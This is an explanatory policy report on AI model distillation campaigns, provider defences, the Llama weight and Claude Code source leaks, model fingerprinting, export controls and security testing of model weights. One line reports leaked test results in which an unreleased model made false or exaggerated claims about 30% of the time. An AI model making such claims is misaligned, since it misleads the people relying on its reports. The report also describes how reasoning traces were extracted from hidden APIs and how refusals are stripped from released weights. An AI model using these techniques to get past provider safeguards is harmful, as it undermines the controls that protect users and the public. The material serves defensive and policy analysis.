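If Anthropic had limited every account to 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba's spring campaign would have needed 6,400 accounts to sustain its average of 640,000 exchanges a day. That is about a quarter of the number it had. A limit of 10 would have raised the requirement to 64,000 accounts, but it would also have made the service useless for most paying customers.

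A cap does affect campaigns that concentrate their traffic. On Alibaba's busiest day, a limit of 100 exchanges per account would have reduced the total from 3 million to 350,000 unless Alibaba had brought in more accounts. A few accounts may also have been much busier than the averages suggest. But a cap mainly raises the number of accounts a copier has to buy, so its value depends on how expensive accounts are.

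*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market in which Chinese users pay 70–90% less than the official price for Claude. Resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits in bulk and sell their customers' conversations to model makers. Researchers, programmers and hobbyists also buy from this market, so it would survive even if every AI company stopped using it.

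Limits work better for a business with few customers. The small insurance-claims company described earlier might serve 40 insurers, each with a signed contract and a known volume of claims. If one insurer sends ten times as many requests as it has claims, the company can call and ask why. An imitator would need fewer answers to copy such a narrow model, but it would have trouble posing as thousands of insurers.

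### Defences and what they cost honest customers

Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Each defence at the interface involves a version of this trade-off.

Identity checks are meant to limit the supply of accounts. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts whose holders don't provide it. Uren reports that intermediaries respond by using forged documents or sending agents to low-income countries to recruit people who will complete the check in person. These workarounds make accounts more expensive, but perhaps not by enough to deter a large company. If a verified account cost $20, 25,000 of them would cost $500,000, a small expense for a company the size of Alibaba. The checks also require honest customers to hand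 over identity documents, and those without acceptable ones lose access. Checking only suspicious accounts reduces the number of honest customers affected.

Providers detect copying by looking for connections between accounts, since a single request rarely reveals anything. In Anthropic's example, any analyst might send a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing are further clues. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before acting, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little. Even banning a whole group may only delay the organisation. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool.

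Relayed requests are harder to detect by their content because real people wrote them for their own purposes. Transcripts from resellers are even harder to detect, since the company that trains on them may never contact the provider.

Detection also produces false alarms, and even a small error rate can affect many honest customers. A service with 10 million accounts might have 25,000 that belong to distillers. If its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 22,500 distiller accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones, so about four out of five flagged accounts will be innocent. The provider can reduce that share by requiring several independent signals, but it will then miss more distillers.

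Hiding a model's reasoning protects the most useful training data. The major American providers now show customers a summary of the reasoning, or nothing, and keep the full version encrypted. This protection has failed several times in 2026. In August, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's services. The operators OpenAI caught in July had already been doing this, and Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of the same. Another flaw in OpenAI's service came to light in October. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Xint had used it to recover reasoning from OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint didn't report training a model on what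 it recovered.

OpenAI has since reported that, in its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures are from its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, as summarised by O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

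A success rate of 0.2% is less reassuring if the attacker can find out which attempts work. At that rate, 10 million varied attempts would succeed 20,000 times. In one campaign Anthropic observed, a company tried more than 12,000 different requests, found the few that revealed Claude's reasoning and built a larger operation on them. The provider therefore has to notice a successful attempt and block the technique it used before the attacker can repeat it.

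Customers lose out when providers hide a model's reasoning. O'Shei points out that they pay for the reasoning tokens and use them to see when an automated process is going wrong. A developer who can read an agent's reasoning may notice, before the agent deletes anything, that it has abandoned its instructions. Some newer protections also restrict ordinary editing. If a developer changes an earlier message in a conversation, OpenAI's service now discards the reasoning that followed it. Anthropic prevents new API accounts from changing anything before Claude's reasoning. Developers often make such changes for innocent reasons, such as shortening a long conversation.

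Providers can also alter a model's outputs to make them less useful for training a copy. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes adjusting the model's choice of tokens so that its reasoning is much less useful for training while the model remains useful to customers. A copier may notice the altered text and discard it, a problem that *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) addresses. Antidistillation sampling is less relevant to a service that already hides its model's reasoning.

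The September advisory recommends a more aggressive version, in which providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, but inform legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way to know. In the example above, that would be almost 100,000 customers, some of whom might rely on the answers for medical or engineering work. A banned customer can at least appeal or go elsewhere. Secretly degrading answers is hard to justify unless the provider is nearly certain that the customer is distilling, and in that case it could close the account.

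The surest defence against distillation is to limit who can use the model. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. Uren argues that the temporary US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they stopped everyone from using the models.

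A provider can restrict particular abilities instead. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's ability to find security flaws but gave up because the model's safeguards interfered. Z.ai's staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they considered less protected. One provider's defences may lead copiers to target a competitor's model.

### How good are the copies?

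Kratsios's April memorandum stated that models built through these campaigns do not replicate the full performance of the originals. This matches how distillation works, because the student starts from its own weights, which limit what it can learn, and is trained only on the teacher's behaviour on the prompts the copier sent.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes copying the model less effective. OpenAI recently trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from the teacher model's exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries. OpenAI compared the two groups of students with each other, so the results don't show how close either came to the teacher.

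Anthropic says its own distillation experiments produced large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It also found that distillation could improve dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the training material contained little about those subjects, apparently because better general reasoning helps across subjects. Its September report gives no figures for these results, so the size of the gains is unclear.

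Moonshot's Kimi K3 also shows signs of closely imitating Claude's style. Panfilov and colleagues gave Kimi a physics problem and the first sentence of Claude Opus 4.8's hidden reasoning about it. Kimi's answer had the same opening heading as Claude's and a nearly identical first sentence. This fits the accusation that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, but it is a single example, the researchers had supplied the opening of the reasoning, and a model can copy another's phrasing without matching its ability.

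Sokhansanj doubts that distillation explains much of the Chinese companies' progress, because DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models yet had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax in Anthropic's February figures. That argument is now weaker, since the US agencies say DeepSeek had been distilling several American companies' models since late 2024, so its 150,000 exchanges with Claude were only part of the total. Anthropic also later counted 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks. Neither fact shows how much the data helped.

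A proper test would involve training the same starting model twice, once with the harvested answers and once without, and comparing the results. The companies accused of taking the data are the ones that could run this test with it. Sokhansanj suggests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study the question, including whether open-weight models would give a copier the same benefit.

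The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an average of four months in Epoch AI's measurements, a gap that roughly reflects the combined effect of distillation and independent work. Distillation probably explains part of how quickly open-weight models catch up, especially in coding and agentic tasks, which the campaigns targeted most. It can't replace a strong starting model, a lot of computing power or skilled engineers. A company that only imitated would always trail the model it copied, because it can't start until that model is on sale.

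Even an imperfect copy can be dangerous. Anthropic points out that its safeguards against misuse don't transfer to a model distilled from Claude. A distilled model that is somewhat worse than Claude at finding software flaws, but never refuses to look for them, might be more useful to a criminal than Claude.

### What the law has added

Terms of use are hard to enforce, especially against a company in China that used false names, and providers have mostly responded to distillation by closing accounts. As of December 2026, no provider appears to have sued anyone for distilling its model. Sokhansanj mentions an earlier suit that included a trade secret claim over jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), but the parties settled before a court considered the merits.

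Events since July may have improved a provider's chances of winning a trade secret claim. Sokhansanj, writing that month, thought such a claim very unlikely to succeed because distillers received only the kind of answers any customer could get. He wrote that the case would be different if they could obtain full reasoning that the provider kept private, but he saw no evidence of that. Within three months, Panfilov and colleagues had shown that it was possible, and OpenAI and Anthropic had reported companies doing it. A provider that encrypts its model's reasoning can argue that it took reasonable measures to keep the reasoning secret and that getting around the encryption was improper. It would still have to show that the reasoning had value as a secret and that the defendant was responsible for the accounts used to obtain it.

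Sokhansanj considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act more promising, at least against a distiller that loses its access and returns with false or stolen credentials. In *United States v. Cuomo*, the Second Circuit upheld convictions under the Act of people who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to reach protected records. Anthropic reports that proxy services use stolen API keys, which looks quite similar. But it would be hard to prove that the AI company buying the access knew how its supplier got it.

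In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions. The bill doesn't appear to have become law by December, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new session begins in January 2027. The bipartisan proposal from October would provide only guidance on defence.

The government could also act under its existing powers. Just Security, a law and policy journal, has published a proposal to apply them in escalating phases. One option is the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts American exports to listed companies. Uren cites a Reuters report from June that the department had planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but that the administration held back to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting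 28M Claude Responses*, Alibaba is already on a separate US list of "Chinese military companies" and has challenged that designation, though the dispute isn't about distillation.

Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that administration officials threatened sanctions again in July. But no sanctions specifically for distillation appear to have followed by December. The five Chinese entities that the US sanctioned in October were linked to Linwei Ding's theft of documents from Google.

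Sanctions would also have to avoid penalizing ordinary distillation. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios calls legitimate distillation vital to open AI development and objects only to covert copying on an industrial scale. A rule that draws this distinction would probably have to target the false accounts and stolen credentials, since a student model's training looks much the same whether or not its developer had permission.

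Penalties would matter most to companies with something to lose in the US. Anthropic has pointed out that Alibaba is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and does business there, so American regulators and investors have some leverage over it. They have much less over a reseller that sells access through disposable accounts and can reopen under another name.

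## Responding when code or weights have escaped

Closing accounts stops an imitator from collecting more of a model's answers, but it has no effect on files that have already left the company. The two best-documented leaks from AI companies are those of Meta's Llama weights in 2023 and the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in March 2026. In both cases, strangers had copied the files many times before the owner sent its first legal notice.

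### The order of work

A company that discovers a leak can usually work through five steps:

1. Close the source. The company withdraws the faulty release, cancels the stolen login or disconnects the compromised server.
2. Preserve evidence. It saves its access logs before its systems overwrite them, and records who posted the files and when. It should do this before asking anyone to delete a post.
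3. Send takedown notices to the sites that host copies.
4. Sue the people it can identify, or ask a court for an emergency order.
5. Change whatever it still controls, such as passwords, encryption keys and the servers that leaked software connects to.

The order of the response steps depends on how far the files have spread. If a departing engineer has the only stolen copy of the small insurance-claims company's model, the company should go to court on the first day, because a court order against one person could still recover the file. The company also can't leave replacing any leaked passwords and keys until the end.

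Takedown notices are the quickest legal tool because no judge is involved. Under section 512 of the DMCA, a website avoids liability for what its users upload if it promptly removes material that a copyright owner complains about, so most sites comply without examining the claim. If the user replies with a counter-notice, the site restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Keeping contested material offline for longer therefore requires a copyright that the owner can defend in court.

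### Llama in 2023

Meta offered Llama to academic, government and non-profit researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists four versions with 7 to 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the largest takes up about 130 gigabytes and the smallest 14, so ordinary people could store them. 4chan users soon claimed to be running the model on their own computers, according to a Vice report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

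Meta could not effectively stop the leak at its source, because it had deliberately sent the files to many outsiders, and each recipient could pass them on. It could stop approving applications for access, but people could still download the files by torrent without using Meta's servers.

On 20 March, 17 days after the torrent appeared, a contractor acting for Meta complained to the code-sharing site GitHub about llama-dl, a repository (a project's folder of files) that helped people download the model. In Meta's notice (2023), the contractor asserted that all or most of the repository's forks, or copies made by other users, infringed too. GitHub therefore disabled the whole network of 403 repositories, but this did not affect the torrent.

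The owner of llama-dl sent a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not cover the material. GitHub restored the repository, and Meta apparently took no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which cites Business Insider.

Meta had several likely reasons to stop there. To keep the repository offline, it would have had to sue and persuade a judge that it owned a copyright in the weights, which was doubtful. If it lost, others would have learned that they could ignore its notices. Even a win would have removed only a convenient download tool while the files kept circulating. The claim was also awkward for a company that had trained its models on other people's copyrighted works without permission. Meta wasn't selling access to Llama, so it had no subscription revenue to protect. It soon began releasing later versions under licences that allowed much wider use.

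In a June 2023 letter, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley blamed Meta more than the leaker. They wrote that Meta should have known the model would spread, given its "seemingly minimal protections", and asked whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API or a restricted environment on its own machines. Either would have kept the weights under Meta's control, though researchers studying a model's internal workings would have needed more than an ordinary API.

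### How the source of Claude Code got out

Claude Code runs on the customer's computer, so Anthropic has to give customers the program, but it distributes a compressed version that is very hard for people to read. The program reads files, runs commands and sends text to the Claude model on Anthropic's servers, and the model's output determines what the program does next.

On 30 March 2026, Anthropic uploaded version 2.1.88 of one of its programs to npm, a public registry from which programmers download software. The package included a source map, a debugging file that connects the compressed program to the original code. Trend Micro, a security company, says the tool that built the package creates source maps by default, and a configuration file did not exclude them. The map pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's own cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000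 lines of its own source code* (2026).

A researcher, Chaofan Shou, found the map and posted about it on X. The archive held about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. Anthropic withdrew the package, but *Inside Claude Code*, another DeepLearning.AI report, says users had already forked the code more than 40,000 times.

Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said that no customer data or credentials had leaked. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. An automatic check that rejects any release containing a source map would be an easy way to prevent a third leak.

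The files showed how Claude Code manages its memory, how it divides work among several agents, and how more than 40 tools request permission before acting. They also revealed unreleased features and internal test results. In one entry, a version of an unreleased model made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. A competitor who has read the files will still know all this after they are removed from a website.

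### From 8,100 repositories to 97

Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. Some reports mistakenly describe this as 8,100 notices. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub removed one repository containing the leaked code and its entire network of forks.

Many of the forks GitHub disabled were copies of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which developers are free to fork, and had nothing to do with the leak. One, belonging to a developer known as Theo, contained only a proposed edit and none of the leaked source. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its takedown request to one repository and 96 forks (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*), about 1% of what GitHub had disabled.

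GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* requires copyright owners to investigate each fork and name it in the notice, because forks can differ greatly from the original. GitHub makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories if the owner says that all or most of the forks infringe. It applied the exception to Llama in 2023 and to 438 repositories after an Anthropic notice in March 2025. The exception makes some sense because nobody can inspect thousands of forks quickly, but it also means that the least careful notices remove the most material. Jenkins reports that GitHub received 2,661 notices in 2025, which affected 47,288 repositories, an average of about 18 per notice.

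The wrongly blocked developers had little legal recourse, because the DMCA makes the sender of a takedown notice liable for knowingly misrepresenting that material infringes, not for an honest mistake. The loss of goodwill probably hurt Anthropic more than any legal liability, since the people it blocked were the programmers it hopes will buy Claude Code. A company in the same position should name the specific copies it has checked and send further notices as it finds more.

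### Was the rewrite a clean-room one?

Before most of the copies were taken down, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's coding assistant Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language, Python. The result, claw-code, reached 100,000 bookmarks faster than any earlier project on GitHub. Elon Musk's xAI, an Anthropic competitor, gave Jin credit to use its models for the work. The rewrite was still online a month later, and the project's page, *Claw Code*, shows a later version written almost entirely in a third language, Rust.

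Jin called it a clean-room rewrite. Bean, Kinney & Korman's *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission*, a law firm's analysis, explains that a clean room needs two teams. The first studies the original and writes down what it does. The second, which has never seen the original, writes new code from that description. The method helps prove that the second team created its work independently, since people can't copy what they have never seen, but it isn't a special defence in the Copyright Act.

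The American software company Altai discovered that one of its programmers had reused code from a former employer, Computer Associates, so it had programmers who had not seen that code write a replacement. In 1992 the Second Circuit held that the replacement did not infringe Computer Associates' copyright.

Claw-code doesn't fit this description. Its developer, writing as instructkr, says that the session ran "from reading the original harness structure to producing a working Python tree" (the harness is the software around the model), so the same process read the original and wrote the replacement. The claim would be stronger, though still new, if one AI agent had written a specification and another had worked only from that. Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI* asks whether an AI agent can serve as the clean team if it may have seen the code during training. Codex is unlikely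 to have trained on source code that had leaked hours earlier, so the problem for claw-code is what the developer and the agents read that night.

Even if claw-code fails the clean-room test, Anthropic would still have to prove infringement by showing that the rewrite took protected expression, such as the program's detailed structure, and not just its methods. A line-by-line translation into Python would probably infringe, much as an unauthorised translation of a novel would, but a new program that borrowed only the idea of a three-part memory would not. Deciding which description fits claw-code better would require a detailed comparison of the two programs, which no court has made.

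Anthropic could also turn to trade secret law, which protects methods too. Federal law covers people who use a secret they know was disclosed by accident, provided they learned this before relying on it. Jin plainly knew the disclosure was accidental. But Anthropic itself published the code, for the second time in just over a year, so a defendant would question whether its precautions were reasonable. By the time a court heard the case, thousands of people would have read the code, and much of it would no longer be secret.

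### Two programs written largely by machines

Jenkins cites a report that Claude Code wrote around 90% of its own code. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* notes that the law hasn't settled how much human involvement copyright requires when a person works with an AI system. O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote?* asks whether a company can send a takedown notice for AI-written code.

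Anthropic can probably claim copyright in the leaked code if people wrote or substantially shaped some of it. If the model wrote 90% of the code and people wrote the rest, the human share is about 51,000 lines, and anyone who mirrors the whole archive copies those lines too. Engineers may also have rearranged or heavily edited the model's output. Anthropic therefore had a reasonable claim against exact copies. Its claim against Jin's rewrite is weaker because Jin may have taken mostly structure, and Anthropic would have to show that a person designed the parts that reappeared.

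The owner of an American work must register it and disclose which parts a machine generated before suing for copyright infringement. The takedown procedure requires neither step, so Anthropic could use it to get copies removed quickly without revealing how much of the code its engineers had written.

Codex wrote most of claw-code, so Jin may own little copyright in it either. In that case anyone, including Anthropic, could copy the parts Codex wrote, and an open-source licence would be hard to enforce. But this gives Jin no defence against Anthropic, because infringement depends on how much protected material from Claude Code is in claw-code. Jin's contribution determines only whether Jin owns the new code. Jenkins conflates these two issues by suggesting that the rewrite lacks originality and is therefore a derivative work.

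Like Meta, Anthropic had to argue against its own interests. Tech Policy Press points out that the company was enforcing copyright after taking nearly the opposite position in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued it for training on their books.

### Why the model stayed safe

The leak exposed the program that customers run but none of Claude's weights. The npm package never contained them, because Claude Code only sends requests to the model. Someone with the complete source code still needs an account to use Claude, and Anthropic can close that account.

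Claude stayed safe because Anthropic kept it on separate systems that were not used for publishing. Limits on outgoing data played no part, since the 59.8-megabyte source map would take only about eight minutes to send even at 1 megabit a second.

Anthropic could also still change the software on its own servers. After such a leak, a provider can replace exposed internal addresses, reject outdated versions of the program and look for new attacks based on the leaked code. Roy Paz, a security researcher whom Nolan interviewed, thought details of internal interfaces might help skilled attackers work around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic could respond to such an attack by updating its service, but Meta had no service through which it could update the leaked Llama files.

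A competitor could connect either the leaked harness or claw-code to a different model. Anthropic might lose some customers as a result, but the competitor would not have the Claude model.

### What people can do with escaped weights

A stolen weight file lacks the protections that a provider places around a hosted model. With a hosted model, filters check prompts and answers, the provider's staff look for suspicious patterns across accounts, and the provider can ban a customer or fix a weakness for everyone on the same day. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* notes that businesses lawfully running open-weight models take over the work of controlling access, monitoring use and blocking harmful content. A criminal with a stolen model has no reason to do this work.

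An escaped weights file contains the model's trained refusals, but anyone who has it can remove them with further training. Henderson and Lemley found no reliable way to prevent harmful modification of released weights, although researchers are working on methods that make such changes more expensive.

People already modify models that developers released on purpose. Heretic, a free software project, automatically removes refusals from open-weight language models. Henderson and Lemley mention a 2024 California lawsuit over websites that made sexual images of people without their consent. The complaint described how operators had modified open-source image models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that anyone with enough computing power can use open weights for cyberattacks.

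Hosted models get misused too. Blumenthal and Hawley acknowledged that criminals had used ChatGPT for malware and phishing while it was entirely under OpenAI's control. But OpenAI could see some of that activity, close accounts and adjust the model, none of which it could do for a copy on someone else's private server.

The danger a leaked model adds depends on what people could already download. A leaked model that leads the field at finding software flaws could give attackers an advantage of several months, going by Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in cyber capabilities. The model's size still limits who can use it. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs about a terabyte of fast memory, which is more than a home computer has, but a gang could rent or steal access to servers with enough.

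After weights escape, the provider still has its own copy of the model. It can run the model on widely used software to find flaws, report them to the companies that maintain the software, and tell cloud providers what to look for. This won't recover the weights, but it may leave attackers with less to exploit.

### Proving that a model is a copy

The owner of leaked source code can usually show copying by comparing it with the suspected copy. But a thief can retrain stolen weights, rename the model and offer it only through an API, so the owner needs other evidence.

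Comparing weights is a very effective way to detect copying if the owner can get the suspect model's weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models. Its statistical tests correctly identified every pair that shared an origin, and they still worked when one model had been trained much further. A thief can defeat the simplest version by rearranging the weights. The paper also offers a more robust test for that case, which separated related from unrelated models but doesn't give an exact probability of error.

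A company seldom has a rival's weights before it sues. It can prepare for this by fingerprinting its own model, usually by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. The owner can then check for the fingerprint by sending a few prompts to the suspect's public service. Xu, Wang and colleagues tested this kind of fingerprint on 11 language models in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024). It did not affect the models' normal behaviour, and it survived lightweight forms of further training. But a thief who expects the check can filter strange prompts or answers, so a missing fingerprint doesn't prove that the model wasn't stolen.

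Several fingerprints are much better evidence than one. If an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each secret answer, and the answers are independent, its chance of giving five out of five is one in 10 billion.

A different kind of mark, like the one Brown and colleagues developed, lets a provider identify which copy leaked. If Meta had given each Llama applicant a uniquely marked file, it might have identified the leaker, but that would not have stopped the torrent.

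To detect models trained on its own model's outputs, a provider can watermark the text by slightly favouring certain words in a pattern only it can check. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that traces of the pattern can pass into a model trained on that text. With access to the suspect model's weights, they could detect these traces even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, with less than a one in 100,000 chance of a false match. That is convincing against a single suspect, but a company that tested two million public models at the same threshold would expect about 20 false matches, so it needs other grounds for suspicion before relying on a match.

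A fingerprint match shows that one model derives from another, but not who took the files, whether the current owner knew, or which law makes the copying unlawful. The match is therefore most useful in a trade secret case, alongside access logs and evidence about the people involved.

### Licences for weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes weights on purpose can attach conditions. Cooley lists common ones, including limits on commercial use, bans on certain purposes, attribution requirements and bans on using the model to improve a competing one. The developer can sue people who accept the licence and then break it, although the licence may be unenforceable if the weights are not copyrightable. Llama's non-commercial licence in 2023, for example, bound the approved researchers but not people who got the weights from the torrent.

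Meta's current licence lets it terminate a user's rights for any breach and requires the user to delete the model, according to ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms. Meta has no technical means of checking that a user has deleted it.

Such licences still influence people who have something to lose. In May 2026, Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic project about modified versions of Llama. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that the project removed them from every repository it controlled. Meta didn't have to prove its rights in court because the project, which was identifiable and had public accounts, chose to comply. Anyone who had already downloaded the modified versions could keep using them. A large company's lawyers will probably also insist on following the licence, so these terms restrain careful businesses far more than criminals.

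### Export controls after release

Export controls let a government forbid companies to send certain goods, software or technology abroad without a licence. In the US they also cover "deemed exports", which means releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country. They can therefore apply to a laboratory that lets a foreign engineer open its weight files.

The US added some model weights to its export control list in January 2025. The rule covered only closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. The Trump administration rescinded it that May.

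On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, this was the first time the US had applied export controls to an AI model rather than the chips used to train it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order was lawful, since users received answers and never saw the weights, architecture or code. It accepts that giving someone the weights would probably count as releasing technology.

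For physical control, how quickly the order took effect matters more than the legal argument. Anthropic could obey within hours because both models ran on its own servers. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model under a very permissive licence. Z.ai could not have switched off the copies that people then downloaded, even if ordered to.

US export rules also exempt software that is already widely available to the public. It isn't obvious that a thief should be able to create that exemption by posting a stolen file, and the government could still prosecute the thief. But a ban on sending the file abroad achieves little once people abroad have it. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that the courts have not decided whether weights are a form of speech, so a rule requiring a licence to publish them might also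 face a constitutional challenge.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most plausible one, because a large model is useless without them and they can't be copied the way a file can. Restricting chips could limit how many copies of a stolen model a hostile group runs and how fast it can retrain them. It would do much less against a small model, or against a group that already has enough chips or can rent them under a false name.

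## Testing whether the controls hold

Courts and export rules are unlikely to get weights back once they have leaked. Directors, customers and regulators therefore need to know in advance whether a company's protection works, but most of them can rely only on what the company tells them.

### Making the claim testable

Nobody can test a claim such as "our weights are secure", because it doesn't specify an attacker or a time period. A company could instead claim that ten professional hackers with $1 million and one engineer's stolen login could not copy the weights out within 90 days while the security team tried to stop them. It could then test that claim by hiring people to attempt the theft under those conditions.

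A simulated attack, known as red-teaming, usually works better if the company gives the testers a login at the start. A patient attacker will probably get one eventually, and testers who spend their whole contract on phishing emails never reach the defences around the weights. To avoid harm if the theft succeeds, the testers should try to copy a dummy file that is as large as the real one and has the same protection.

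Dummy transfers also show how quickly the company would notice a theft. If testers start ten slow transfers and the security team notices six within a week, the chance of detection is about 12% a day. A thief sending a compressed trillion-weight model at 1 megabit a second would need 13 days, and the team would catch the theft about 82% of the time. At 100 megabits a second, the transfer would take about three hours, and the chance of catching it would fall below 2%.

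A few failed test attacks are weak evidence that the controls hold. A type of attack that succeeds 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing five times in a row. After 20 failures in a row, a board could rule out a success rate above 14% with 95% confidence, but only for attackers who resemble the testers. A successful attack is more informative because it reveals a route that the company can close.

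Test results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic uses Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software, and reports that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for only 629 (Anthropic, 2026). A company may pass a test in January, and in June someone may use an AI model to find a flaw in software the company runs.

Even well-guarded networks have such flaws. In June, a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during an exercise with intelligence agencies, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The Next Web (2026) cautions that such a result demonstrates speed and isn't evidence of an actual breach. If a company's testers get in, somebody else could have done so too, and the company must then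 search its logs to find out whether anybody did.

Those logs need checking too. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. An auditor can pick 50 occasions from the storage system's records when someone opened the files, and look for the matching approvals. The sample should come from those records because a list of approvals would omit any access that nobody approved. The number of exceptions also matters. In 2025, Anthropic said its next steps included reducing both the exceptions to its controls and the ways of bypassing them.

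| What the company shows | What it supports | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| A security certificate | The company follows documented procedures | Does the certificate cover the machines that hold the weights? |
| A reward scheme for reporting flaws | Outsiders have tried the systems that the rules let them touch | Do the rules let anyone try to reach the weights? |
| A simulated attack | These testers succeeded or failed by the routes they tried | What did the company forbid them to try? |
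| A review of access records | The people who opened the weights had permission | Could someone open them without leaving a record? |

The small insurance-claims company described earlier can't afford a long campaign by ten professionals, but it could hire one tester for two weeks and ask an engineer from another team to try to walk out with a dummy file.

### Where laboratories stand

Companies rarely say which RAND security level (SL) they have reached. In the talk *Security* (30 May 2025), Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower.

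This was a personal estimate, and Thiergart said that no public statement confirmed it. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and deals with people from across the industry, so is better placed to judge than most outsiders. The Task Force wants companies to spend more on security, which gives its leaders a reason to emphasise weaknesses. But the estimate may even have been generous, because Thiergart also mentioned that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware, including laptops. SL2 requires weights to stay on servers, so a laboratory that allows this hasn't fully met SL2.

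The estimate is 18 months old, and both defences and attackers have improved since. In February 2026, Anthropic was still somewhat short of SL3 because its protections excluded some insiders, though its October prototypes of isolated networks suggest that it is working on some of the higher levels' requirements.

Anthropic publishes more about this than many companies do, but a rival that publishes less could have better or worse security. The EU's AI Office may know more from the reports that providers send it.

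### Whom did Anthropic promise to stop?

In 2025, Anthropic found that stating which attackers a company means to stop is harder than it looks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, included a set of requirements called the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard. Anthropic promised that models under this standard would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

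Anthropic's standard covered activist and criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, and state programmes that attack many targets with known methods. It excluded about ten private groups with resources similar to a state's, and states that target Anthropic specifically. It also covered Anthropic's employees, except those who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. The policy called these exceptions sophisticated insiders, and an update on 14 May 2025 excluded them, the same month Anthropic released its first model under the standard.

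Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued as follows:

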